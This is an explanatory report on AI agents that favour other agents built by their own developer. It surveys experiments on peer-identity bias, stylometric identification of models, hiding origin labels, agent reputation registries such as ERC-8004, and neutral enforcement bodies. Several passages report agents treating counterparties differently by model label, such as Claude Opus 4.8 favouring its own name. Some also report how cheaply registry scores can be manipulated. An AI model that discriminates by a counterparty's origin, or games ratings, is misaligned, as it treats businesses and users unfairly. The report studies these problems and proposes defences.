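| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |

With sources shown, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements over medicine and kept its own in 19%. With sources hidden, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, showing the sources pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 and towards their own in two. Hiding the sources narrowed the gap between switching and keeping in 16 combinations, but didn't always remove it. On medicine, Llama-8B went from favouring its peer's answer to favouring its own about as strongly.

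Hiding the sources also changed which mistakes the agents made. On the medical questions, correct Qwen-32B agents adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.3% less often, while wrong ones adopted a peer's right answer only 14.9% less often. But the groups' overall accuracy hardly changed on the models tested for it, so these results support hiding sources to make agents judge arguments more evenly, not to improve their answers.

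These results support hiding origin only indirectly. All the agents in a debate ran on the same model, so no developer's agents could be favoured over another's, and the agents were usually biased towards the other agent, not themselves. But the experiment does show that agents can weigh the same argument differently depending on who they think made it, and that removing the attribution usually reduces the difference. A purchasing agent has to know which seller made which offer and what it has already promised, so it would need pseudonyms, which hide less than removing attribution altogether.

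### Hiding names in only one place

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested the effect of removing actual model names from TRUST, a working system in which three agents score political statements. A fact-checking model sends the agents background information, and if their scores differ too much, each sees the others' scores and reasoning and can revise its own score. Both the background information and the shared scores and reasoning came with model names.

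Dietrich measured how far agents moved towards the other agents' average score on 30 statements, with five runs of each. In one condition, Dietrich removed the names only from the scores that agents showed one another. In the other, the fact-checker's name went too. The table gives the effect of visible names, in points on a scale from −2 to +2. A positive number means that agents moved further towards the others when they could see the names:

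| Agents in the group | Names removed from shared scores only | Names removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| All GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Dietrich's explanation is that names in the two places have opposite effects, which cancel out when a designer hides only one of them. A company that tested partial concealment would then wrongly conclude that names didn't affect its agents.

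The warning is sensible, but the evidence for cancellation is weak. None of the effects is statistically significant. When Dietrich repeated the condition with all names visible, the Gemini group's score changed by 0.062, more than the 0.037 attributed to the names. The mixed group most resembles a market with several developers, and its agents moved slightly less towards one another when they could see names. A designer should still hide names everywhere before testing, because if names remain visible somewhere, a null result could mean either that agents ignore origin or that they learned it there.

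### Can an agent's writing give it away?

Deleting every name leaves the agent's prose, and models from different companies write differently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. They then asked five other models, or in some cases the same ones, to name the writer of each text without giving them a list of candidates:

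| Model making the guess | Right company, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right company, for the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the clues were punctuation habits. The guessing models associated curly quotation marks with GPT, a mix of curly and straight ones with Gemini, and spaces around dashes with Claude. An orchestrator could standardise these easily. Other clues would be harder to remove, such as GPT's tendency to point out gaps in the evidence or Claude's dry wit.

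Guesses about the exact model were much less accurate. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model behind only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It also made systematic mistakes about companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Claude-based purchasing agent that favoured sellers that wrote like Claude might therefore also favour sellers based on Kimi. In evolutionary models, such mistakes weaken the ethnocentric strategy.

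Giving an agent a restricted role doesn't necessarily hide which model is writing. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Dietrich gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models the same instructions for analysing political statements and removed the models' names. A small classifier trained on such analyses identified the model family almost perfectly, scoring 0.978 out of 1 on statements it had never seen. One clue was that GPT-5.2 often called claims "not verifiable as stated". An agent's messages in a market may be harder to identify than an essay, because they are shorter and the task dictates much of their content.

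Without labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right family from a list of four about 70% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance. Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6% when its prompt included 40 labelled examples. A purchasing agent that has seen a few weeks of messages with origin labels would have similar examples in its log, which is another reason to hide labels from the first meeting onward.

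Identification gets harder when the kind of text and the version of the model are both new to the method. In that case, the method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was right 74% of the time. Models from the same developer vary in how easy they are to tell apart. The best classifier in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 92.3% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 62.2% for two of the smaller Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing.

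The orchestrator could have a single model rewrite every message so that all sellers sound alike. Dietrich recommends this kind of paraphrasing to remove the traces completely. But it would add cost and delay, and a careless rewrite could change the terms of an offer. It also wouldn't hide content. Desai and colleagues found that after an AI rewrote texts by people, models could still identify some of the writers from the content. A fixed form with fields for price, quantity and delivery date would reveal less and cost less, but sellers couldn't use it to negotiate over anything the form doesn't mention.

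### Recognising an origin and acting on it

A classifier can find traces of an agent's origin that have no effect on what agents do. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each agent's messages were to the models in the game. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable, by at most 0.07 nats per character, or about 7% more probability per character on average. This difference adds up over a long message, so a classifier might be able to use it to identify the sender's family. The difference was present with true labels, false labels and no labels, but factions formed only when labels were visible.

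The researchers also measured how likely each model was to vote the same way as a particular peer. Without labels, models were only slightly more likely to vote with peers from their own family. With labels, this preference was larger, and it followed the label even when the label was false. The agents therefore mostly didn't use the stylistic clue available to them. Claude Opus 4.8 also went by the displayed name when it controlled a purchasing budget.

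Neither result rules out favouritism based on style. The models in the group games were fairly small and may have been poor at recognising one another. Opus had a displayed name to rely on, so it had no need to look for other clues. In a market without labels, a stronger model would have a reason to guess other agents' origin from their style, and would be able to do so.

To favour its own family, an agent also only needs to tell whether another agent belongs to that family. This seems easier for models than identifying members of other families. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked older models from five families to identify one another from maths solutions, code, summaries and other answers. The models were consistently best at recognising their own family.

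However, agents don't always use what they infer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents in bargaining experiments often worked out early and accurately what their partner wanted, but didn't reliably use this to make better trades. This finding may not apply to origin, which the study didn't test, because using a partner's preferences in a long negotiation takes planning, while giving a familiar-sounding seller a slightly better price doesn't.

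A company could test whether hiding origin stops its purchasing agent from favouring one developer's sellers. It would give the agent the same offers under three conditions: with origin labels, with only pseudonyms, and with pseudonyms and messages that a single model has rewritten without changing the terms. If the agent pays that developer's sellers more in the second condition but not in the third, it is probably reacting to how they write. The company should measure prices and acceptance rates, because an agent that can identify every seller's developer may still treat them all alike. If the company also wants to know what the agent can guess, it should ask after the deals are done, since asking earlier could draw the agent's attention to origin.

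### The information that disappears with the label

An agent can give another agent better help when it knows which model the other runs on. In a second experiment in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, one model wrote guidance to help another solve maths problems. Telling the first model which model it was helping raised weaker solvers' accuracy by up to 10%, apparently because the first model then gave them more structured explanations. Stronger solvers barely benefited. A designer could probably keep much of this advantage by telling the helper what the other agent needs, such as short numbered steps, instead of naming its model.

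The loss is harder to avoid when origin predicts honesty. Suppose a buyer gains 1 point from a deal with an honest seller and loses 4 from a deal with a dishonest one. Company A's agents are honest 95% of the time and company B's 70%, and each company supplies half of the sellers. The average value of a deal is then

- with A's agents, 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75
- with B's agents, 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50.

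If the buyer can see origin, it deals with A's agents, refuses B's, and averages 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 points per meeting. If it can't see origin, it faces sellers that are honest 82.5% of the time. Dealing is worthwhile above 80%, so the buyer accepts everyone and averages 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.125 points.

Hiding origin therefore reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.25 points per meeting. In a market with 100 sellers from each company, it lets B's 70 honest agents trade, but also its 30 dishonest ones. Refusing B's agents was justified discrimination in this case, though it harmed the 70 honest ones.

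Concealment can also close the market. If A supplies less than 40% of the sellers, the average deal with an unknown seller loses money, so a careful buyer refuses everyone. A's honest agents then lose their sales too, and nobody gains from the concealment.

### What happened when employers saw less

Employers have faced a version of this problem. In a French trial, the public employment service removed names from some of the résumés it sent to hiring firms. The trial covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV anonymes, en France*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that firms randomly assigned to receive anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that received ordinary ones.

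The economists give two explanations. The firms had volunteered, so they may have been more open to minority candidates than other firms and had less bias to remove. Names could also help minority candidates, because an employer who knew a candidate's background might excuse a weak point in the résumé, such as a gap in employment. Employers couldn't do this once the names were removed.

American "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms, so that people with a record get a fairer chance. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent fictitious applications before and after such laws took effect, and found that the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants widened. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree. A likely reason is that some employers who could no longer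 see criminal records guessed at them from race, which harmed Black applicants who had no record.

A purchasing agent could fall back on a crude guess in the same way. Return to the 200 sellers, and suppose that 20% of A's agents and 80% of B's write their offers in free text, while the rest use a compact format. The format has nothing to do with honesty within either company. Once origin is hidden, the buyer finds that 25 of the 100 sellers that write free text are dishonest, compared with 10 of the 100 that use the compact format. It does best to refuse everyone that writes free text:

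| What the buyer goes by | Honest sellers refused | Dishonest sellers accepted | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin label | 70 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | 0 | 35 | 0.125 |
| Message format | 75 | 10 | 0.25 |

Here, going by format turns away more honest sellers, lets in more dishonest ones and earns the buyer less than going by the label. But the buyer still prefers using format to having no clue at all, so it has a reason to look for such clues. The designer could remove this clue by requiring a common format, but the buyer might find others.

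The French trial is closer to hiding an agent's origin than ban-the-box laws are, because it hid the group marker. Ban-the-box laws hide a fact about the individual and leave a group marker visible, which is the reverse of hiding an agent's origin and keeping its record. The second explanation for the French result could plausibly apply to agents too. A purchasing agent that knows R's agents always write tersely can ignore the tone, but without the label it might mistake a terse reply for evasion. The first explanation would matter if a marketplace made concealment optional, since the companies whose agents already deal fairly might be the first to join.

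Hiding origin from agents may be harder than hiding it from employers, because a few paragraphs of text could be enough for an agent to identify it. But agents are much easier to test than recruiters. A company can show its agent the same offer thousands of times with different details changed, and find out which clues it uses. It can then remove those clues or instruct the agent to ignore them, and test it again.

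Better information about individual sellers would reduce guesswork. A buyer that knew which of the 200 sellers were honest would deal with all 165 of them, including B's 70, and refuse the other 35. It would average 0.825 points per meeting, more than twice what it earns by relying on the origin label. No real record of sellers' honesty is that accurate, but even an imperfect one could be more useful to the buyer than knowing which company built the agent.

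## Can a reputation registry shared by all developers replace the origin label?

A reputation registry open to every developer could replace the origin label that agents see, but its operator would still need to know each agent's origin to tell whether praise came from the agent's own developer or from outsiders. In models of reputation, agents that consult the same records and judge conduct by the same rule help almost everyone, whereas separate records can produce favouritism even among agents that have no preference for their own group. Real registries are much less reliable. On ERC-8004, an open registry for AI agents, hardly any of the ratings that researchers checked came with evidence of a deal, and a few cents could change a typical agent's score.

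### Rules for judging conduct

A reputation registry relies on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. An agent that passes on a warning about faulty chairs loses 1 point but earns a good mark that brings it help later, including from agents it has never met.

The registry needs a rule for turning conduct into marks. The simplest is image scoring, under which an agent gets a good mark for helping and a bad mark for refusing. But agents also get bad marks for refusing to help cheats. For example, if seller 4071 has a bad mark for hiding faults from other agents, and R's agent therefore withholds a warning from it, R's agent gets a bad mark too.

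Two other rules take the recipient's mark into account. Under simple standing, R's agent keeps its good mark whether it helps or refuses seller 4071. Under stern judging, it keeps its good mark only if it refuses, because helping a cheat counts as bad conduct.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped an agent with a good mark | Good | Good | Good |
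| Refused an agent with a good mark | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped an agent with a bad mark | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused an agent with a bad mark | Bad | Good | Good |

### Separate records produce favouritism

If each developer kept its own registry, its agents could end up favouring one another without anyone intending it. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, modelled a large population divided into groups of equal size. Each group has one observer, which marks every agent and shares its marks only with its own group. All observers use the same rule for insiders and outsiders, and agents help anyone with a good mark, whatever their group. The only flaw is that observers occasionally give the wrong mark.

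Let θ be the chance that two agents who meet belong to the same group, and μ the chance of a wrong mark. Agents help their own group with probability 1 − μ under both simple standing and stern judging. They help other groups with probability of about 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ under simple standing, but only 1/2 under stern judging. For four equal developers, random meetings and a 1% error rate, this gives:

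| Rule | Help for own group | Help for other groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 62% |

Stern judging does so badly because one wrong mark leads to others. Suppose Q's observer wrongly gives a seller a bad mark, while P's observer correctly gives it a good one. P's agent helps the seller. P's observer approves, but Q's observer gives P's agent a bad mark for helping a cheat. Q's agents then refuse to help P's agent, and P's observer gives them bad marks for refusing an agent in good standing. Eventually, each group's marks for outsiders are no more accurate than chance. Under simple standing, helping earns a bad mark only by mistake, so fewer disagreements spread.

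A single shared registry prevents these disagreements. Agents would still refuse to help an agent with a wrong mark, but everyone would see the same mark, so nobody would get a bad reputation for refusing. With one set of records, both rules sustain almost full cooperation whenever the benefit of help, b, exceeds its cost, c.

If developers insist on separate records, simple standing is fairer but may not last. With four equal developers, random meetings, c = 1 and b = 3, agents that help everyone would do better than agents that check records. They would spread, and a market full of them would be easy to exploit. Stern judging is stable at these payoffs, and competition could also push developers towards it. In simulations with 8 and 20 groups, groups using stern judging always earned more than groups using simple standing when help was worth twice its cost. When help was worth six times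 its cost, groups using simple standing did better as long as few groups used stern judging.

### Judging an agent by its company's record

Sharing records doesn't help much if agents look up only the company. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models agents who know the individual reputations of their own group's members but only a single reputation for each other group. Observers may use different rules to judge insiders dealing with each other, insiders dealing with outsiders, and members of other groups dealing outside their own. Masuda checked all 4,096 combinations of rules, each with 16 ways for agents to act on the reputations.

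Some combinations led to full cooperation across groups, while under others agents helped outsiders half the time or never. No combination could support both full cooperation and favouritism, so a designer who tells agents to help outsiders will fail if the judging rules still reward refusal. When observers had to use one rule for all three kinds of dealing, only full cooperation was stable, under either simple standing or stern judging. This is a good argument for a registry with a single published rule.

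However, cooperation is stable only if more than c/b of meetings take place within groups. With c = 1 and b = 3, more than a third of an agent's meetings must be with its own group, but with four equal developers and random meetings, only a quarter are. An agent that refuses to help an outsider keeps all of c, the amount it would have given up by helping, while the damage to its group's mark is spread across all the members. Only members of its own group can punish it, because only they see its individual record.

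A developer that controls its whole fleet is in a different position because it bears all the damage to the company's mark. In Masuda's model, whenever b exceeds c, full cooperation withstands a change in behaviour by an entire group. A company record might therefore restrain P itself, but do little to restrain a customer who configures one of P's agents to cheat.

Treating outsiders as interchangeable can also ruin cooperation without any shared records. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 agents that learned from their own dealings with ten regular partners each. The agents belonged to two groups that differed only in name. Each agent estimated p, the chance that a partner would help if it helped, and q, the chance that the partner would help if it refused. It helped when

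pb − c > qb, or equivalently p − q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of receiving help by more than a third. When agents kept a separate estimate for each partner, they helped about 84% of the time, whatever the partner's group. When they kept one estimate for the whole out-group, cooperation between groups collapsed but cooperation within groups survived. A refusal by one outsider lowered an agent's estimate for all outsiders. The agent then refused outsiders that had done nothing wrong, and they responded by refusing its whole group.

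More groups reduced the damage, since fewer of an agent's partners belonged to any one out-group. With two groups, agents couldn't sustain cooperation between the groups even when each agent had only three partners. Company records would thus be riskier in a market that two developers dominate than in one with twenty of similar size.

A recent model by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, is more favourable to stereotypes. They searched for pairs of a judging rule and a strategy that sustain cooperation and resist rivals, and found 25 when everyone judged individuals and 60 when rival strategies relied entirely on a general impression of the population. But that impression reflects how well a strategy is regarded, not a group label, and only the rare agents that follow a rival strategy use it. The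 model therefore doesn't support judging agents by their developer. At most, it suggests that a registry that has to summarise agents in groups should group those that behave alike, such as deployments with the same model version and settings. Wei and colleagues also describe work by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which stereotypes can help or hinder cooperation, depending on how agents share information, and can spread even when they reduce cooperation.

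### What a record should follow

The designer has to decide what each record describes:

| The record follows | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An instance (one running copy of an agent) | One copy's fault doesn't affect the others | The copy may shut down after one task, before it has enough ratings |
| A deployment (the agent as one business runs it) | It describes what a buyer actually deals with | A dishonest business can start again under a new name |
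| A model version | Ratings build up quickly and reveal shared faults | Every business suffers for one business's bad instructions |
| A company | A bad record is hard to discard | It works like an origin label with a score attached |

It seems best to keep the main record for each deployment. The stronger models in Chen's experiments already give an individual's record more weight than its group's, so they could make good use of deployment records. Separate notices are better for faults in a model version, and each notice ends when the developer fixes the fault.

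A deployment may behave differently after its model changes. Suppose a seller's agent completes 90 of 100 orders correctly, switches to a new model, and completes only five of the next ten correctly. Keeping the whole record gives it 95 out of 110, or 86%, which hides the decline. Counting only the new orders gives 50%, but that rests on just ten orders. If each old order counts for a tenth of a new one, the old record counts as nine correct orders out of ten, for a total of 14 out of 20, or 70%.

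Cairn, the rating platform described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026), applies a gradual version of this discount. Agents can look up a service before using it and submit ratings with evidence afterwards. Older ratings count for less, and the score accounts for how much evidence there is. But a rating's age is an imperfect guide to whether the agent has been updated since. An agent can change overnight, and one that hasn't changed for a year still loses the benefit of its early record.

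Applying the discount when an update occurs would be more accurate, if the registry's operator learns of the update. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system for naming agents. Its example name combines a version number, "v1.0.0", with a web domain, "payments.example.com". A registry could keep one record for the domain and another for each version. Agents would need to see a pseudonym instead of the domain, since a domain can reveal who built the agent. The rules must also stop a business with a bad record from escaping it by announcing a trivial update, and one with a good record from keeping it by presenting a major change as minor.

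### An open registry in practice

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for registering and rating agents. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the standard began operating on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain, so no single company can quietly rewrite it. The standard's three parts cover identities, ratings, and independent checks of an agent's work. The third part was not yet running on the main blockchains in May 2026.

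Each agent gets a number and a link to a registration file with its name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, allows the owner to edit this file or transfer the identity. The file doesn't have to name the agent's model or developer. A seller could replace its agent's model, or sell the identity to another business, and the ratings would stay with the identity.

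Both drafts required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, which makes spam harder but also lets an agent avoid critics. In the version in use, anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate it, without having to prove that a deal took place (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*).

Anyone can also read the ratings. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays on the ledger with a note that it no longer counts. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found no withdrawals in the period it covers. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, such as proof of a refund, but the standard doesn't appoint anyone to decide who is right. If R's agent posts an unfair rating, P's seller can object to it but can't get it removed. Removing it would require a body that both developers trusted to be neutral.

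Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026, and ASPERN's live tracker, *Where anyone was rated*, showed about 2.36 million across compatible blockchains in early December. Far fewer of these are working agents; in May, only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that declared a service. ASPERN also counted 912,753 ratings, 34% of which came from ten addresses. About 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents seldom rate other agents and that most feedback comes from ordinary user accounts.

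Xiong and colleagues checked the ratings on the three blockchains for evidence and signs of manipulation:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
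| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, because an honest platform might set up accounts for many customers. But reviewers in the largest flagged groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and tags. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

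The scores are easy to move partly because the standard summarises ratings with a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm changes the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this but still allows inflation. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and the median agent on each blockchain needed only one such rating. On Base, that rating cost about 1/259 of the 70 cents the median agent had received in payments.

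Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a payment or task. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, so even a simple limit would help. Proof of payment offers limited protection, since a seller can pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. The researchers also want changing a score to cost more when more money depends on it, because faking a reputation currently costs far less than the payments at stake.

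ERC-8004 also keeps separate records of the same agent, because each blockchain has its own registry. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the same research forum, would link an agent's identities with a signature from the owner and prevent the combined identity from being transferred. But this wouldn't make the scores comparable, because reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100 and even revenue in dollars. Agents would still have no common rule for judging conduct.

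### Discarded names and fake identities

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheat can't abandon it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that letting people change names freely harms honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have started again.

Suppose a dishonest seller can gain $40 by shipping broken chairs and then register under a new name for free. If buyers treat newcomers like established sellers, it can do this repeatedly. Buyers could pay every newcomer $2 less per chair for its first 20 chairs. Starting again would then cost the dishonest seller $40, which cancels its gain, but each honest newcomer would lose $40 too. Friedman and Resnick found that no arrangement can do much better than penalizing newcomers in this way while names are free.

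They suggested charging for names, or having an intermediary give each participant one pseudonym that can never be replaced. The intermediary would check each applicant's identity without revealing it to the other participants. For AI agents, it could issue one pseudonym per deployment and refuse another to a business that only wants to escape its record. ERC-8004 has no such check, and a single Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents.

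A refundable deposit would cost honest sellers less than a fee. If each seller deposits $50 and loses it for cheating, the dishonest seller can expect to lose $10 overall on the broken chairs, provided someone always catches it. If the chance of being caught is one half, the deposit has to be more than $80 to make cheating unprofitable.

When new names are easy to get, one business can also pose as many satisfied customers. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes tying payments to the trust that honest agents have extended, to limit what these fake customers can gain. If honest agents trust a cheat's agents with $500 in total, the cheat can't raise that limit by creating a thousand more identities, however highly the fake agents rate one another. But a newcomer needs someone to trust it first, and if P's agents extend trust mainly to other P-built agents, the limits will reproduce their favouritism.

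### Praise from the same developer

Agents from one developer can distort a score without any fake identities. Suppose a P-built seller has 100 ratings, all from real customers. Sixty come from P-built buyers and average 0.95, and 40 come from other developers' buyers and average 0.70. The pooled score is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85.

R's seller has an average score of 0.80, entirely from outsiders. A buyer built by Q that relies on the pooled scores will choose P's seller, although buyers like itself have given that seller lower scores.

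The gap between 0.95 and 0.70 could arise because P's buyers exaggerate, the seller treats them better, or P's private message format causes fewer mistakes between P's own agents. Whichever is true, Q's buyer should expect something closer to 0.70 than 0.85. If P's buyers really do get better service, they might rightly expect 0.95, but showing them that figure would reward a seller for favouring them and reveal the seller's origin. Giving every buyer the outsiders' average avoids both problems.

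Discarding the in-group ratings altogether can waste information, especially when a seller has few others. The registry could count each one as a fraction w of a normal rating:

score = (60w × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70) / (60w + 40).

With w at 0.25, the score is 0.77, but P's agents can still raise it by writing more ratings. Another 100 in-group ratings of 0.95 would bring it to 0.825. Capping the combined weight of in-group ratings is safer. If they count for at most a tenth of the total weight and their average stays at 0.95, the score can't exceed 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.725, no matter how many ratings P's agents write.

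All of this requires the registry's operator to know who made both the seller's agent and the buyer's. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of accounts that share a source of money. That would catch one business with many accounts, but not P's customers, which are separate businesses that fund their own accounts. The operator would need verified information about each agent's developer, and could withhold that information from other agents.

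The registry would also need to record each agent's base model. P's and Q's agents may run on the same model, and Claude Opus 4.8 favoured recipients labelled with its own model name. If the registry tracks only the company behind the wrapper, it will treat these agents' ratings of each other as independent when they may not be. A sensible precaution is to compare average ratings for pairs that share a wrapper company, pairs that share a base model and pairs that share neither, and to give ratings less weight only in the groups where they are inflated.

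Outsiders' ratings can be biased too. Buyers built by Q, R and S might mark P's seller down because of its origin, if they discover it, or because their developers compete with P. In that case, 0.70 is too low. Records that don't depend on the buyer's opinion, such as delivery dates and refunds, would help show whether the raters or the seller is biased. If P's seller delivers late to 5% of both P-built buyers and the others, but the two groups give it very different marks for punctuality, the raters are biased. If it delivers late to 5% of P-built buyers and 30% of the others, the seller is giving the others worse service.

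### Newcomers and small developers

Reducing the weight of in-group ratings has very little effect on small developers. If buyers choose sellers at random, a developer that supplies 40% of the buyers gets about 40% of its ratings from its own agents. A developer that supplies 1% gets almost all of its ratings from other developers' agents, so nearly all of them keep their full weight.

Small developers suffer more from having no record at all. A buyer that finds no ratings for a seller may fall back on the origin label, or guess the origin from the seller's writing, and then choose a seller from a company it knows. Strict filtering of ratings can make this worse. On Base, removing the flagged ratings would leave most rated agents in the same position as newcomers.

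The registry could give a new deployment its company's average as a starting score. That would often be more accurate than giving every deployment the same score, but P's new agents would benefit from thousands of past orders that an equally good agent from a new company lacks. This would bring back the origin label at the point where it most excludes small developers. A common starting score is fairer if buyers have an easy way to find out which agents are reliable.

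Small trial orders are one way to test newcomers. If 70% of newcomers are honest and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example (a gain of 1 point with an honest seller and a loss of 4 with a dishonest one), a buyer loses an average of 0.5 points on a full order with a newcomer, but only 0.05 on a trial order a tenth of the size. If the trial reveals which sellers are honest, the buyer can then place a full order with each of them, gaining an average of 0.7 points per newcomer tested.

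A shared registry makes the result of one trial useful to every buyer, but it tempts each buyer to wait for someone else to run the trial. The marketplace could solve this by having buyers from different developers take turns placing trial orders. A new seller would then start with ratings from several developers' agents instead of depending on its own developer's agents. Some dishonest sellers will fill small orders properly to win a large one, a form of camouflage that Chard included in simulated attacks on Cairn. The marketplace can limit the damage by gradually raising a seller's maximum order size as its record grows.

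Deposits need similar care. A flat deposit of $500 for each deployment means little to a large company, but a small developer with 20 customers would have to find $10,000 before any of their agents made a sale. If the deposit instead depends on the value of a seller's unfinished orders, a shop with $60 of chair orders to fill has to set aside much less than one with $6,000.

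## What would make an enforcement body neutral between developers?

An enforcement body is neutral between developers if swapping the origins of the agents in a case would leave its verdict unchanged. Independent funding and appointments make neutrality more likely, and the most direct way to check for it is to resubmit cases with the origins swapped. Language models could judge most disputes, but many favour text from their own model family. Panels of models from different families reduce this bias without removing it.

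The body would settle disputes, for example when P's purchasing agent reports that twenty chairs arrived broken and R's seller insists they left the warehouse intact. It would impose penalties, such as keeping a seller's deposit or suspending the seller from the market. It would also test whether agents and platforms discriminate by origin, for instance by sending a marketplace two applications that differ only in the developer's name. A reputation registry, by contrast, only records what each side reports.

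Penalties can get agents to help outsiders, but one-sided penalties create a new kind of favouritism. If the enforcement body punished developer R's agents for refusing to help developer P's, but let P's agents refuse without penalty, R's agents would give help and get none back.

### Why would developers accept its verdicts?

An enforcement body's verdicts have little force if other agents ignore them. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models whether individuals would follow a public institution's judgements of others instead of making their own. The individuals play the donation game. Some always help, some never do, and discriminators help only those in good standing. The institution has one or more observers, who each watch a different interaction and jointly publish a mark for every individual. A very strict institution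 gives a good mark only if all its observers approve, while a very tolerant one needs only one to approve.

Suppose each observer approves of an honest agent 96% of the time and of a cheat 10% of the time. With two observers, the strict institution gives good marks to 92% of honest agents and 1% of cheats, while the tolerant one gives good marks to 99.8% of honest agents and 19% of cheats. Which works better depends on the rule for judging conduct. Strict institutions produced the most cooperation under stern judging and simple standing. Tolerant ones did under image scoring, where honest agents easily get bad marks for refusing to help cheats. Two observers were usually enough. Even with a well-designed institution, the population ends up either with discriminators or with individuals that never help, depending on the initial mix.

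The researchers then placed one follower of the institution among 49 discriminators who judged privately. Under stern judging, following tended to spread if the institution was strict, but not if it was tolerant. A follower of a tolerant institution helps almost everyone, including many whom its neighbours consider cheats, and the neighbours think worse of it for doing so. Under stern judging and simple standing, following generally spread less easily when private judges already considered how the recipient looked to the helper, because they had fewer disagreements for an institution to remove. But once everyone follows a suitable institution, the practice is stable, because anyone who returns to private judgement will sometimes refuse to help an agent that the others consider good, and the others will refuse to help that individual in turn.

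This suggests that developers benefit from accepting verdicts largely because others accept them. The first developer to join could lose by it, so a new body should recruit several at once. But the model doesn't include groups. If P supplies 40% of the agents and tells them all to ignore a verdict against one of their own, they can still trade with each other. The body would then need a penalty that doesn't depend on P's cooperation, such as keeping a deposit the body already holds.

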